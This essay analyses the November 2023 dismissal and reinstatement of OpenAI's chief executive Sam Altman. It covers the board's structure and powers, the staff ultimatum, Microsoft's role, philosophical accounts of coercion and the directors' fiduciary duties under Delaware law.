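# When Employees Overrule a Board: The Legitimacy of Workforce Pressure on AI Company Oversight

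## The OpenAI reversal of November 2023 and the question it raises

On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday night nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors took him back and resigned. On Tuesday the directors agreed to his return, and three of the four who had removed him left the board.

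OpenAI was an unusual kind of organisation, and that matters a good deal in judging whether the employees had any right to do this and whether the directors should have let them.

### What the board controlled

A board of directors is a small group that oversees an organisation's managers but does not run it from day to day. It appoints the chief executive, monitors their performance, and replaces them if they do the job badly. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote in different ones if they are dissatisfied.

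David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in May 2026 that a nonprofit has no owners and pursues a mission, whereas a for-profit corporation pursues profits for its owners (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A nonprofit's directors, he said, owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to that mission. Choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among their most important jobs, and they may properly dismiss him if they conclude that he is not advancing the mission. Schizer was a paid expert for Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company, so his criticisms of OpenAI should be discounted somewhat, but this part of his testimony was a standard account of how nonprofits work.

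An *oversight judgment* is a board's decision on whether the chief executive is fit to lead and is serving the organisation's purpose. OpenAI's board made one when it dismissed Altman.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human ability across every subject, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that this would take billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form would let them raise the money and keep the organization bound to its mission. OpenAI (2019) described their solution, a for-profit company under the nonprofit, which they called "capped-profit". Investors and employees would share in its profits up to a limit. For the first round of investors the limit was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $1 million could receive at most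 $100 million. Any profit above the limits would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its Charter, a published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on matters where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had understood the arrangement to be "structured to resist pressure from investors".

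By 2023 the structure had more layers. The nonprofit owned a management company, which controlled the operating business. A holding company that pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, the employees and the investors owned most of that business, and Microsoft held a minority economic interest in it (TechRepublic, *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*). Microsoft had pledged as much as $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The decision about who ran OpenAI therefore belonged to a board whose members mostly had no financial stake in it, and the people with the most money at stake, including staff, had no vote.

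OpenAI replaced this structure in October 2025, when the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit, the interests of those affected, and a stated public benefit. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and investors hold the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation still appoints and can replace the company's directors. The profit caps are gone and all shareholders now own ordinary equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

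### Five days in November

On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever and the three outsiders formed a majority, and they told Altman of his dismissal over a video call minutes before it took effect.

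The only reason given in the public announcement was that, after what it called a deliberative review, the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. OpenAI (2023) gave no example of what he had concealed or from whom. The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and expressed "utmost confidence" in her. They also removed Brockman as chairman. He was to keep his job but quit within hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), three more departures were reported that evening, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

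The board gave no further explanation, though Murati later testified that she had pressed for one, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Over the weekend she and other senior executives turned against the directors who had promoted her. On Saturday night the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back. Fortune (2023), citing press reports, wrote that the two men were at OpenAI's offices for talks on Sunday and that the executives were asking the board to reinstate them and then resign, with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, already lined up for a new board.

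The directors refused. On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became the company's third chief executive in three days.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wished to follow would join a new AI research unit at Microsoft. The employees therefore already had somewhere to go when their threat became public. In the list of briefings beside The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*, the item on Nadella's announcement is timed at 12:17 a.m. Pacific on Monday 20 November, and the item on the employees' letter at 6:49 a.m.

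*Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, published by Neowin, printed the short staff letter in full. The signatories said that they had built the best models and that their work on safety and governance shaped norms around the world. They wrote that "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" had jeopardised that work and shown that the directors lacked the competence to oversee the company. The leadership team had repeatedly asked for specific facts, they wrote, but "you have never provided any written evidence". They accused the board of negotiating in bad faith and of replacing Murati against the company's interests. They also reported the directors as saying that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

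The threat came at the end. The signatories "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them of a job for every OpenAI employee, and they would do so "imminently" unless three things happened:

- all the current directors resigned;
- the board appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" (Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had once sat on the board);
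- the board reinstated Altman and Brockman.

Headlines tended to report only some of the employees' demands. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) is typical, and omits that the employees also wanted a say in who replaced the board. The executives had already asked for most of the same things on Sunday, and the signatories wrote that they were backing the leadership team's proposal.

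Murati, Sutskever and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, were among the first to sign. By signing, Sutskever demanded his own resignation as a director. He wrote on X the same morning that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Reports give different totals because employees kept signing the letter throughout Monday, 20 November. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported about 500 names that morning and more than 700 by the afternoon. Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported 738 of about 770 employees at 5:10 p.m. Eastern time. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) cited people with direct knowledge who put the total at 747 of 770 by the end of the day. Many later accounts give 745. Each of the last three counts is about 96 or 97 percent of the staff.

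The employees' letter did not work at once. On Monday night the directors were still holding out and, according to one person close to the negotiations, were ready to find out whether the employees would really leave. Meanwhile, venture investors were exploring legal action, and one of them, Vinod Khosla, publicly called on Shear to quit. Rival AI companies were courting OpenAI's customers and researchers. Nobody can say for certain that the letter would have succeeded without these other pressures.

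On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman. Brockman also came back, and Murati returned to her old post. OpenAI announced a new initial board of Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point. The new board promised an independent review of what had happened.

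The employees' threat to leave won them most of what their letter had asked for, without anyone having to carry it out. In his message to staff, Altman wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee". He and Brockman got their jobs back, and one of the two directors the letter had suggested became chair. But Hurd, the other, did not join the board, and D'Angelo stayed, so the demand that every director resign was not fully met.

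### The reasons the directors gave later

The fullest account of why the board acted came two and a half years later, in sworn testimony. Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, alleging that they had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit towards profit. Most of the people involved in the dismissal testified at the trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, either in person or by video.

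Toner testified by video that there had been no single cause. She said the directors spoke among themselves of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. She also named complaints from two members of his inner management team and "his manipulation of board processes", in testimony that Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes from Business Insider. Her most concrete example was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she learned of from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board hearing little, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) noted from the courtroom. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the entire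 board had objected to being left out.

McCauley's account was close to Toner's. She spoke of "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior managers had brought to the directors. She said there had been repeated crises "stemming from Sam's behavior" and that others in the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. This is a serious complaint for a board of part-time outsiders, because nearly everything such a board knows about a company comes from the chief executive and his staff.

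Sutskever had supplied much of the material. According to *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), he spent months gathering evidence before the dismissal, and he confirmed to the jury that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying". So written evidence existed that weekend, although the employees who signed the letter wrote that nobody had produced any.

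This testimony calls for some caution, because Toner and McCauley had lost their seats over the decision they were defending, and Musk's side was using their words against Altman. Altman denied the charge, telling the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". But some of the most damaging evidence came from people who had signed the letter to bring him back, including Sutskever and Murati. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and something completely different to the next. Both said they had backed his return because they feared the company would otherwise collapse. Since signatories and ousted directors described Altman in much the same way, it is hard to attribute the whole complaint to wounded pride. The jury rejected Musk's suit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the suit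 concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, and the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right about Altman.

An earlier inquiry had examined the dismissal directly. In December 2023 a committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They found that the old board's public statement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and its reasons, and that the dismissal fell within its "broad discretion". But they also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer, and had not foreseen that the dismissal would destabilise the company. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not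 to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Murati similarly testified that her own problem with Altman was the chaos he created, not safety.

The best-known finding, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", leaves open that it could have justified removal, and the lawyers had just said that the directors were free to dismiss him. OpenAI released only the summary, and their client was a committee of the board that the staff's pressure had helped to install, chaired by a man whom the letter had proposed by name. None of this shows that the lawyers got anything wrong, but outsiders have to rely on the new board's account of the full findings. That board, on which D'Angelo still sat, declared unanimous confidence in Altman and returned him to his seat on it.

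### Legitimacy, and three questions

In a podcast interview quoted in California Insider's account of the trial, Altman said that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". When his own side's lawyer returned to the subject in court, Altman clarified that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him, and appointed its own successors, which means that, on paper, nobody overruled it.

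Power is the ability to get one's way, while *legitimacy* is the right to decide, which gives others reason to accept a decision even if they would have chosen differently. A burglar has power over the contents of a house without any right to them, and a judge can keep her legitimacy even when the losing side detests her ruling and no one enforces it. By Monday night of that week in November 2023, OpenAI's employees plainly had a great deal of power. It is much less clear who had legitimacy, and proper paperwork does not settle the question, because a board can sign all the right documents when it has no real choice left.

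The problem is easier to assess as three separate questions, because people who argue about the episode often answer one and believe they have answered all three.

1. May employees press a board in this way, by threatening together to leave unless it reverses a decision and resigns? This is about the workers and the means they used.
2. May the board give way? This is about the directors, who held their authority for the sake of a mission and had legal duties attached to it.
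3. Does the result deserve acceptance? This is about everyone else. Customers, regulators and members of the public neither signed the letter nor sat on the board, and they have to decide whether to treat the restored chief executive and the new directors as having the right to lead.

The employees' threat to resign, the directors' decision to yield and the new board can each be judged differently. Each employee may have been free to resign, and to say so in advance, while the directors were still wrong to give up an oversight judgment to stop them. Or the directors may have been right to yield, because a company without staff could not serve any mission, while the public still has little reason to trust a board that employees can overrule by threatening to leave. Someone could also think the letter was bullying and still accept the new board, believing the old one had handled its power so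 badly that almost any replacement was an improvement.

Most people who have taken a side give one of two answers. One is that the letter was a check by stakeholders, the people with something at stake in how an organisation behaves. For OpenAI's employees, that was their work, their income and several years of their lives. On this view, the directors had used their greatest power without giving reasons that anyone could examine, and they had no shareholders or voters above them who could object. The people who had built the company objected instead by declining to go on working for a board they did not trust, and the directors gave way to the only group inside the organisation that could hold them to account.

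The other answer is capture, in which a governing body serves an interested group that it ought to oversee. OpenAI's leaders had put a nonprofit board in control of the company so that nobody with a financial stake in it could decide who ran it. The employees had such a stake, with a sale of their shares pending that week, and so did the investors and the partner company that pressed for the same outcome. On this view, the board made the kind of judgment it existed to make, and the people it supervised replaced it for doing so. Every board member since then has known that the board's authority over the chief executive lasts only as long as the staff agree with it.

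## The threat to resign together: how it works and whether it is coercion

On paper, OpenAI's directors had the final say. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, quoted Karen Brenner of New York University's business school as saying they could "essentially take decisions unilaterally". Yet four days after dismissing Altman they backed down, largely under pressure from people with no formal role in the decision.

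### How people without a vote can defeat a board

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a declining organisation can respond in two basic ways. They can leave (exit), as customers do when a shop disappoints them, or they can try to change things by complaining or proposing something better (voice), as citizens do with a government. The two can work together, because managers listen harder to a complaint from someone who could easily leave.

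Staff used the letter to make their voice heard, backed by a threat to leave. Rebecca Givan, who teaches labour studies at Rutgers University, read it in much this way during the crisis. *OpenAI’s Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt* (Hood, Hudson and Atkinson, 2023) quoted her as saying that the workers had probably realised they "didn't have a strong voice" and were getting one by acting together.

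A threat to leave carries little weight if the person making it is easy to replace. Economists traditionally traced power inside a firm to ownership, because whoever owns the machines decides who may use them. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (Rajan and Zingales, 1998) describes another source of power, access to critical resources. A firm lets someone work with its best clients, equipment or ideas, and that person becomes valuable by specialising in them. Chicago Booth, where both economists taught, uses the example of a brokerage that gives a new broker leads to potential clients. If he does well, the clients come to trust him, and the firm needs him more than when he arrived. OpenAI had similarly given its researchers computing power and models that few other employers could match.

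In *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, Rajan and Zingales use the example of the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. In 1994, American fund managers who controlled 30 percent of the shares opposed a generous option package for its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, several key executives resigned after him, and together they started a rival agency that soon won many of the important accounts. The fund managers had acted within their legal rights, but they were left owning part of a badly damaged firm. Rajan and Zingales explain that clients and colleagues had come to rely on Saatchi's talents and would have been much less productive without him, so they were more closely tied to him than to the agency.

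Charan, in *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*, applies the same reasoning to OpenAI, arguing that the company had no factories or shops, only employees "who could disappear at will" and start a competitor. That goes a little too far, because OpenAI also owned its trained models and software, which departing staff had no right to take. But Microsoft already had a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, so staff who moved there would have left less behind than staff who moved anywhere else.

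Acting together also mattered as much as the employees' skills. A researcher who resigns alone loses her colleagues and any unvested shares, which she would keep only if she stayed for a set time. The company can probably replace her. If several hundred people leave for the same place, she keeps her colleagues, and the company has hardly anyone left to train replacements. Each person's willingness to leave therefore depends on how many others they expect to leave, and nobody wants to go first. A growing list of names solves that problem because each signature makes it safer for the next person to sign.

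Finally, Microsoft gave the employees somewhere to go, though their anger came before its offer. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, found an email from that weekend in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. By Saturday evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready to create a new subsidiary on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Rajan and Zingales recommend delayed vesting as a "glue" that holds skilled people in a firm, and matching the unvested equity would have removed that reason to stay.

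The employees may not have known that figure, but Microsoft had assured them all of jobs. Fortune (2023) judged that a pending deal, for which the money had not yet arrived, was "as good as dead" without Altman at OpenAI, so the employees still had a lot to lose by moving to Microsoft. People tend to doubt a threat that would badly hurt the person making it. Microsoft's offer made this threat easier to believe because it made leaving bearable.

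### The board's choice in numbers

A simple calculation shows what the directors were up against. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody on the board is known to have made such estimates. Suppose the directors score each outcome by how well it serves OpenAI's mission:

- 100 if they refuse the demands and the staff stay, so that their decision holds;
- 60 if they yield;
- 10 if they refuse and the staff leave.

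Let *p* be the chance that the staff really leave if the board refuses. On average, refusing is worth

100 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = 100 − 90*p*.

Yielding is worth 60 for certain. Refusing is better only if 100 − 90*p* is greater than 60, so *p*, the chance of an exodus, must be below 40/90, or about 44 percent. These directors are sure they were right about Altman, since they score keeping him out far above taking him back, but they should still yield if they think an exodus is as likely as not.

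Suppose that on Sunday afternoon, before Microsoft's offer, the directors put the chance of a mass departure at 25 percent, reasoning that people threaten to quit in anger and then reconsider because they have mortgages to pay. Refusing is then worth 77.5, so they should refuse. When Nadella announces the offer, they raise the chance to 70 percent, and refusing is worth only 37. Their best decision has changed because Microsoft has made it easier for the staff to leave, although they have learned nothing new about whether Altman was honest with them.

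Expecting many employees to leave would have been reasonable. Nadella, who had more information than most people, testified that he was "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*.

The 44 percent threshold depends on the scores, and directors could reasonably disagree about them. The table changes one score at a time.

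| What the directors believe | Decision holds | Board yields | Staff leave | Refuse if the chance of an exodus is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 10 | 44% |
| The staff would regroup intact at Microsoft | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| They can yield on better terms | 100 | 70 | 10 | 33% |
| Yielding would ruin the board's authority for good | 100 | 40 | 10 | 67% |
| An emptied lab would serve the mission fairly well | 100 | 60 | 50 | 80% |
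| An emptied lab would serve it better than yielding | 100 | 60 | 70 | any level |

The third row fits what happened on the Tuesday, when the directors yielded but got concessions: D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman did not immediately regain his, and the new board promised an independent review. Concessions like these make yielding less bad, so it makes sense to yield at a lower risk of losing the staff. The fourth row covers the opposing worry, that a board which backs down once will never again be able to dismiss a popular chief executive. A director who believes this should accept a much higher risk of losing the staff before yielding.

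The last two rows bear on the remark the signatories found most damning, that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The reasoning is coherent, because a charity that exists to make sure AI benefits everyone could prefer no OpenAI to one under a chief executive its board cannot trust. Directors who believe that should refuse the signatories' demands, however likely the staff are to leave.

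It is unclear whether they would have been right. Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown University, said in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) that splitting up OpenAI's talent would slow innovation, which a cautious director might welcome. But the same director might fear the outcome predicted by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, that a failed OpenAI would scatter teams everywhere and increase competition.

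Microsoft's offer greatly weakened the case for letting the lab empty, because most of the staff would have ended up working together again on much the same technology, at a company with no nonprofit board above it. When Nadella was asked about a collapse of OpenAI, he told the jury, "It all just doesn't disappear," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The offer therefore pushed the directors towards yielding, both by making an exodus more likely and by making its result worse for the mission.

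The directors looked for a way to avoid the choice. Sutskever confirmed in court that the remaining directors met Anthropic, a rival AI company, about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was "not excited" about it. Microsoft probably would not have welcomed the deal either, and may have been able to block it. A 2019 internal OpenAI memo described by GeekWire gave Microsoft approval rights over any merger, and those rights still applied to major changes in 2025.

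The board could also have waited to see who actually left. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so it would have learned a lot about *p* within a few days. But some departures would have been hard to reverse, and rivals were already recruiting. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, was publicly offering to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who sent him a CV.

### Threats, offers and baselines

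The intense pressure on the directors could naturally be called coercion in everyday speech. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, because if it covered every hard bargain, calling something coercion would not help us judge whether anyone had done wrong.

Earlier thinkers, from Thomas Aquinas to Immanuel Kant, mostly tied coercion to force or the threat of force, and by that standard nothing coercive happened at OpenAI. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a broader account, which has shaped most of the later debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version, in which P coerces Q if all of the following are true:

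1. P wants to keep Q from doing something.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. P's claim is that, if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do it.
6. Q holds back partly to make that consequence less likely.

The staff letter seems to fit these conditions if the signatories are P, the board is Q, and the forbidden action is keeping Altman out. The last condition is the hardest to establish because it concerns the directors' reasons. There is some evidence for one director, Sutskever, who testified that he voted for Altman's return to save the company, according to The Indian Express. But he had also signed the letter, so he was both making the threat and subject to it.

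But the list also fits an employee who asks for a raise, has a better offer elsewhere, and gets the money, which most people would call bargaining. To tell coercion from bargaining, philosophers compare a proposal with a *baseline*, meaning how things would have gone without it. The proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not.

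Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what one would predict or what ought to happen. In one of his examples, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave says he will skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how he ought to be treated. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer.

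The predictive baseline is hard to pin down in OpenAI's case. A week earlier, everybody expected the staff to stay, and against that expectation the letter was a threat. But by Monday, many employees had already said they would leave. If the directors already expected an exodus, the signatories were in effect offering to stay on certain conditions.

The moral baseline is clearer than the predicted one, because the board had no right to anybody's labour and the staff were free to leave. If the directors expected the staff to stay, the two baselines disagree, and Nozick's rule uses the one that the person receiving the proposal prefers. The directors would prefer the one in which the staff stay, so the rule counts the letter as a threat. But it would also count an employee's request for a raise as a threat if the employee would otherwise leave, which suggests that the rule is too broad for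 disputes of this kind.

Under Alan Wertheimer's 1987 account, a proposal is coercive if it passes two tests. It must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than they *ought* to be, which usually means violating their rights, and it must leave them no reasonable choice except to give in. The employees' threat to leave OpenAI arguably passes the second test, since an exodus might have left the directors with very little to govern. It fails the first, because resigning would not have taken anything the board was entitled to keep.

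The employees' agreement to put OpenAI's Charter ahead of their own money was not a promise to stay. A critic could argue that it implied letting the board do its job, but that is a weak argument against resigning.

The demand for new directors is more troubling. Wertheimer judges a proposal by what the proposer threatens to do, so asking for Taylor and Hurd does not make a permissible threat coercive. But blackmail shows that the demand matters too. A person may be free to reveal a secret or keep it, and still do wrong by selling their silence. The signatories were free to leave, but they had no claim to choose who sat on the board. By offering to stay if it appointed people like Taylor and Hurd, they used their labour to fill seats that the board had the right to fill. In their defence, they wrote "such as", and anyone who asks for a better board can expect to be asked who should be on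 it.

Wertheimer also allows the baseline to vary with the issue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out. If the issue is what the board could demand of its staff, the baseline is a workforce that may leave at any time, and the ultimatum was not coercive. If the issue is who had the right to choose OpenAI's leaders, one could take OpenAI's own rules as the baseline. Those rules gave the staff no part in that choice, so the ultimatum looks much closer to coercion.

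The plan to move to Microsoft adds little to the case against the employees, who could work where they liked, but it raises the question of whether Microsoft coerced the board. Microsoft made the staff an offer of jobs, and hiring them would have taken nothing from the board that Microsoft owed it, unless Microsoft had promised not to hire its partner's employees. A proposal to cut off computing power that Microsoft had contracted to supply would have been a threat on Wertheimer's account. Confino called this Microsoft's "even bigger trump card", but Nadella said he planned to stay in business with OpenAI.

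### If each may quit, may all threaten to?

Defenders of the letter often argue from each employee's right to resign, but that right does not by itself show that all employees may threaten to resign together. Competition law, for example, generally forbids shops to agree to raise prices, though each may raise its own. Labour law, by contrast, tends to protect workers who jointly refuse to work, mainly because a single worker has so little bargaining power. That reason is weaker for AI researchers whom many Silicon Valley companies were trying to hire.

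The defence also assumes too quickly that if an act is permissible, threatening it is too. The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman holds that a threat is wrong because the threatened act is wrong, which would clear the signatories, since resigning is not wrong. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that this explanation is inadequate. He compares a credible bluff, in which someone threatens harm they do not intend to do, with a false warning about harm from another source. The bluff is likely to be worse, and wrong in a different way, so something about threatening itself must matter.

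Threats and warnings were easy to confuse that Monday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried an X post by the research scientist Noam Brown, who wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". The post reads like a forecast, but Brown had signed the letter and was helping to bring about the outcome he predicted.

Even so, a threat to resign is more defensible than most threats because the signatories had the right to resign without warning, which would have been worse for the board. Announcing their intentions gave the directors a chance to respond. On balance, the threat was hard bargaining rather than coercion. The better objection to the letter concerns what the signatories asked for, since making a threat that wasn't coercive did not give them a right to decide who ran OpenAI.

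### The pressure from investors and Microsoft

Charan wrote that the employees "claimed power for themselves" over the board and won. Hetzner gave more of the credit to Nadella, writing that he "shrewdly forced the board's hand" with a blanket job guarantee. Piedmont Exedra (2026) also places the reinstatement after Microsoft's offer, but the order of events does not establish whether the employees or Microsoft mattered more.

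On Monday, while employees were still signing, South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that other investors were still trying to bring Altman back. Fortune guessed, plausibly, that D'Angelo was hearing from many of his Silicon Valley peers.

Witnesses gave different accounts of how hard Microsoft pushed. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. McCauley remembered that "Satya wanted to restore things to as they had been" and that the directors thought this was the wrong move. According to Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report, Nadella acknowledged helping Altman return. These accounts are compatible, since Nadella could have helped Altman without demanding his reinstatement.

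Text messages from Tuesday 21 November are better evidence of Microsoft's influence over the new board than anyone's memory. Altman asked Nadella and Scott whether they would accept a particular candidate. Nadella wrote "No," and Scott gave one candidate a "Strong strong no." GeekWire described this as "something closer to a shadow veto". Microsoft did not get everything it wanted, since Larry Summers joined the board even though Smith thought it "too risky" to let him help decide Altman's future. But Altman did ask the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?"

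On the Tuesday, Microsoft's executives were commenting on board candidates as Altman negotiated. As far as the messages show, no employee had that kind of say over individual names, although the staff had proposed Taylor in their letter.

The employees' pressure and Microsoft's also depended on each other. Without Microsoft, the employees would have had to threaten to leave for many different companies, which is harder to organise and easier to doubt. If Microsoft had hired only Altman and Brockman, it would still have been the main investor in a company that their old colleagues were running without them. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring them all "was definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for them to leave and join Microsoft's competitors. Because Microsoft made the staff's threat believable, the result cannot count as a simple vote by the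 workforce, even though nearly all of the workforce signed.

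## What directors owe, and whether they may give way

An OpenAI engineer could sign the staff letter or refuse for any reason she liked, including her mortgage, her friendships or her opinion of Sam Altman. The directors had less freedom in deciding how to answer it, because directors hold their power on behalf of someone or something else, and the law limits the reasons for which they may use it.

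### Care, loyalty and purpose

A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, or for a stated purpose, rather than for oneself. OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit corporation under Delaware law, which also governs many of America's largest companies. *The Delaware Way*, from the State of Delaware, says directors owe two duties, care and loyalty.

Directors owe a duty of care, which means learning what they reasonably can before deciding. A director who votes to buy a building without reading the survey violates that duty. Directors also owe a duty of loyalty, which means putting the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Voting to buy the building because the seller is the director's brother violates it.

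A nonprofit's directors also have a *mission duty* to keep it faithful to its charitable purpose. Lawyers often call this the duty of obedience, and some treat it as part of the duty of loyalty. The directors of a cancer charity could not turn it into an opera company, even if they acted carefully and selflessly.

The same decision can therefore be right in one kind of organisation and wrong in another. In an ordinary company, directors serve the corporation and its shareholders. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2024), in a case about Meta, stressed that this means the shareholders of that particular corporation. Such a board can still be generous to its staff. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* quotes the former Delaware judge Leo Strine, who explained that a company may pay higher wages because directors can defend them as raising long-run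 profits. Reinstating a popular chief executive to stop an exodus of staff would be easy to defend on the same grounds.

The directors of a public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI's business took in 2025, must balance profit against the interests of the people the company affects. Those people include employees, so employees' wishes have some weight in their own right. But Delaware's statute gives affected people no right to sue if the directors balance those interests badly.

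| | Ordinary company | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the directors serve | The corporation and its shareholders | A balance of profit, the people affected and a public benefit | The charitable mission |
| A good reason to give way to staff | Losing them would cost shareholders more | Giving way strikes the best balance of the three | Losing them would do the mission more harm |
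| Who can usually sue | Shareholders | Shareholders, generally with at least 2 percent of the shares | The state attorney general, and sometimes fellow directors or members |

OpenAI's board belonged in the last column in November 2023, so employees' wishes mattered only through their effect on the mission. The company's Charter described the duty in grander terms, saying that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty was "to humanity". The law firm Foley & Lardner asked what loyalty to the corporation could mean in that context. A duty to everybody is hard to enforce because directors can claim that almost any decision serves it.

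*Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and the governance scholar Charles Elson, draws the opposite conclusion from the mission's vagueness. They write that directors owe a duty even to a seemingly amorphous mission, and have to be especially disciplined about it when the nonprofit controls a business worth far more than itself.

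### When courts step in

Judges rarely ask whether a board's decision was wise. Under the *business judgment rule*, a Delaware court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the corporation. A challenger must rebut that presumption, usually by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. If the challenger fails, the court leaves the decision alone, even if it turned out badly.

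Directors can lose the presumption. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without seeing any documents about the price. The court objected to how they had decided, and would have objected even if the price had been good.

Nonprofit directors get much the same treatment. Foley & Lardner quotes the Delaware Supreme Court as holding that courts measure their duties by the standards developed for for-profit companies. That should have protected OpenAI's directors both when they dismissed Altman and when they took him back four days later, since a court that refuses to second-guess the first decision will normally refuse to second-guess the other.

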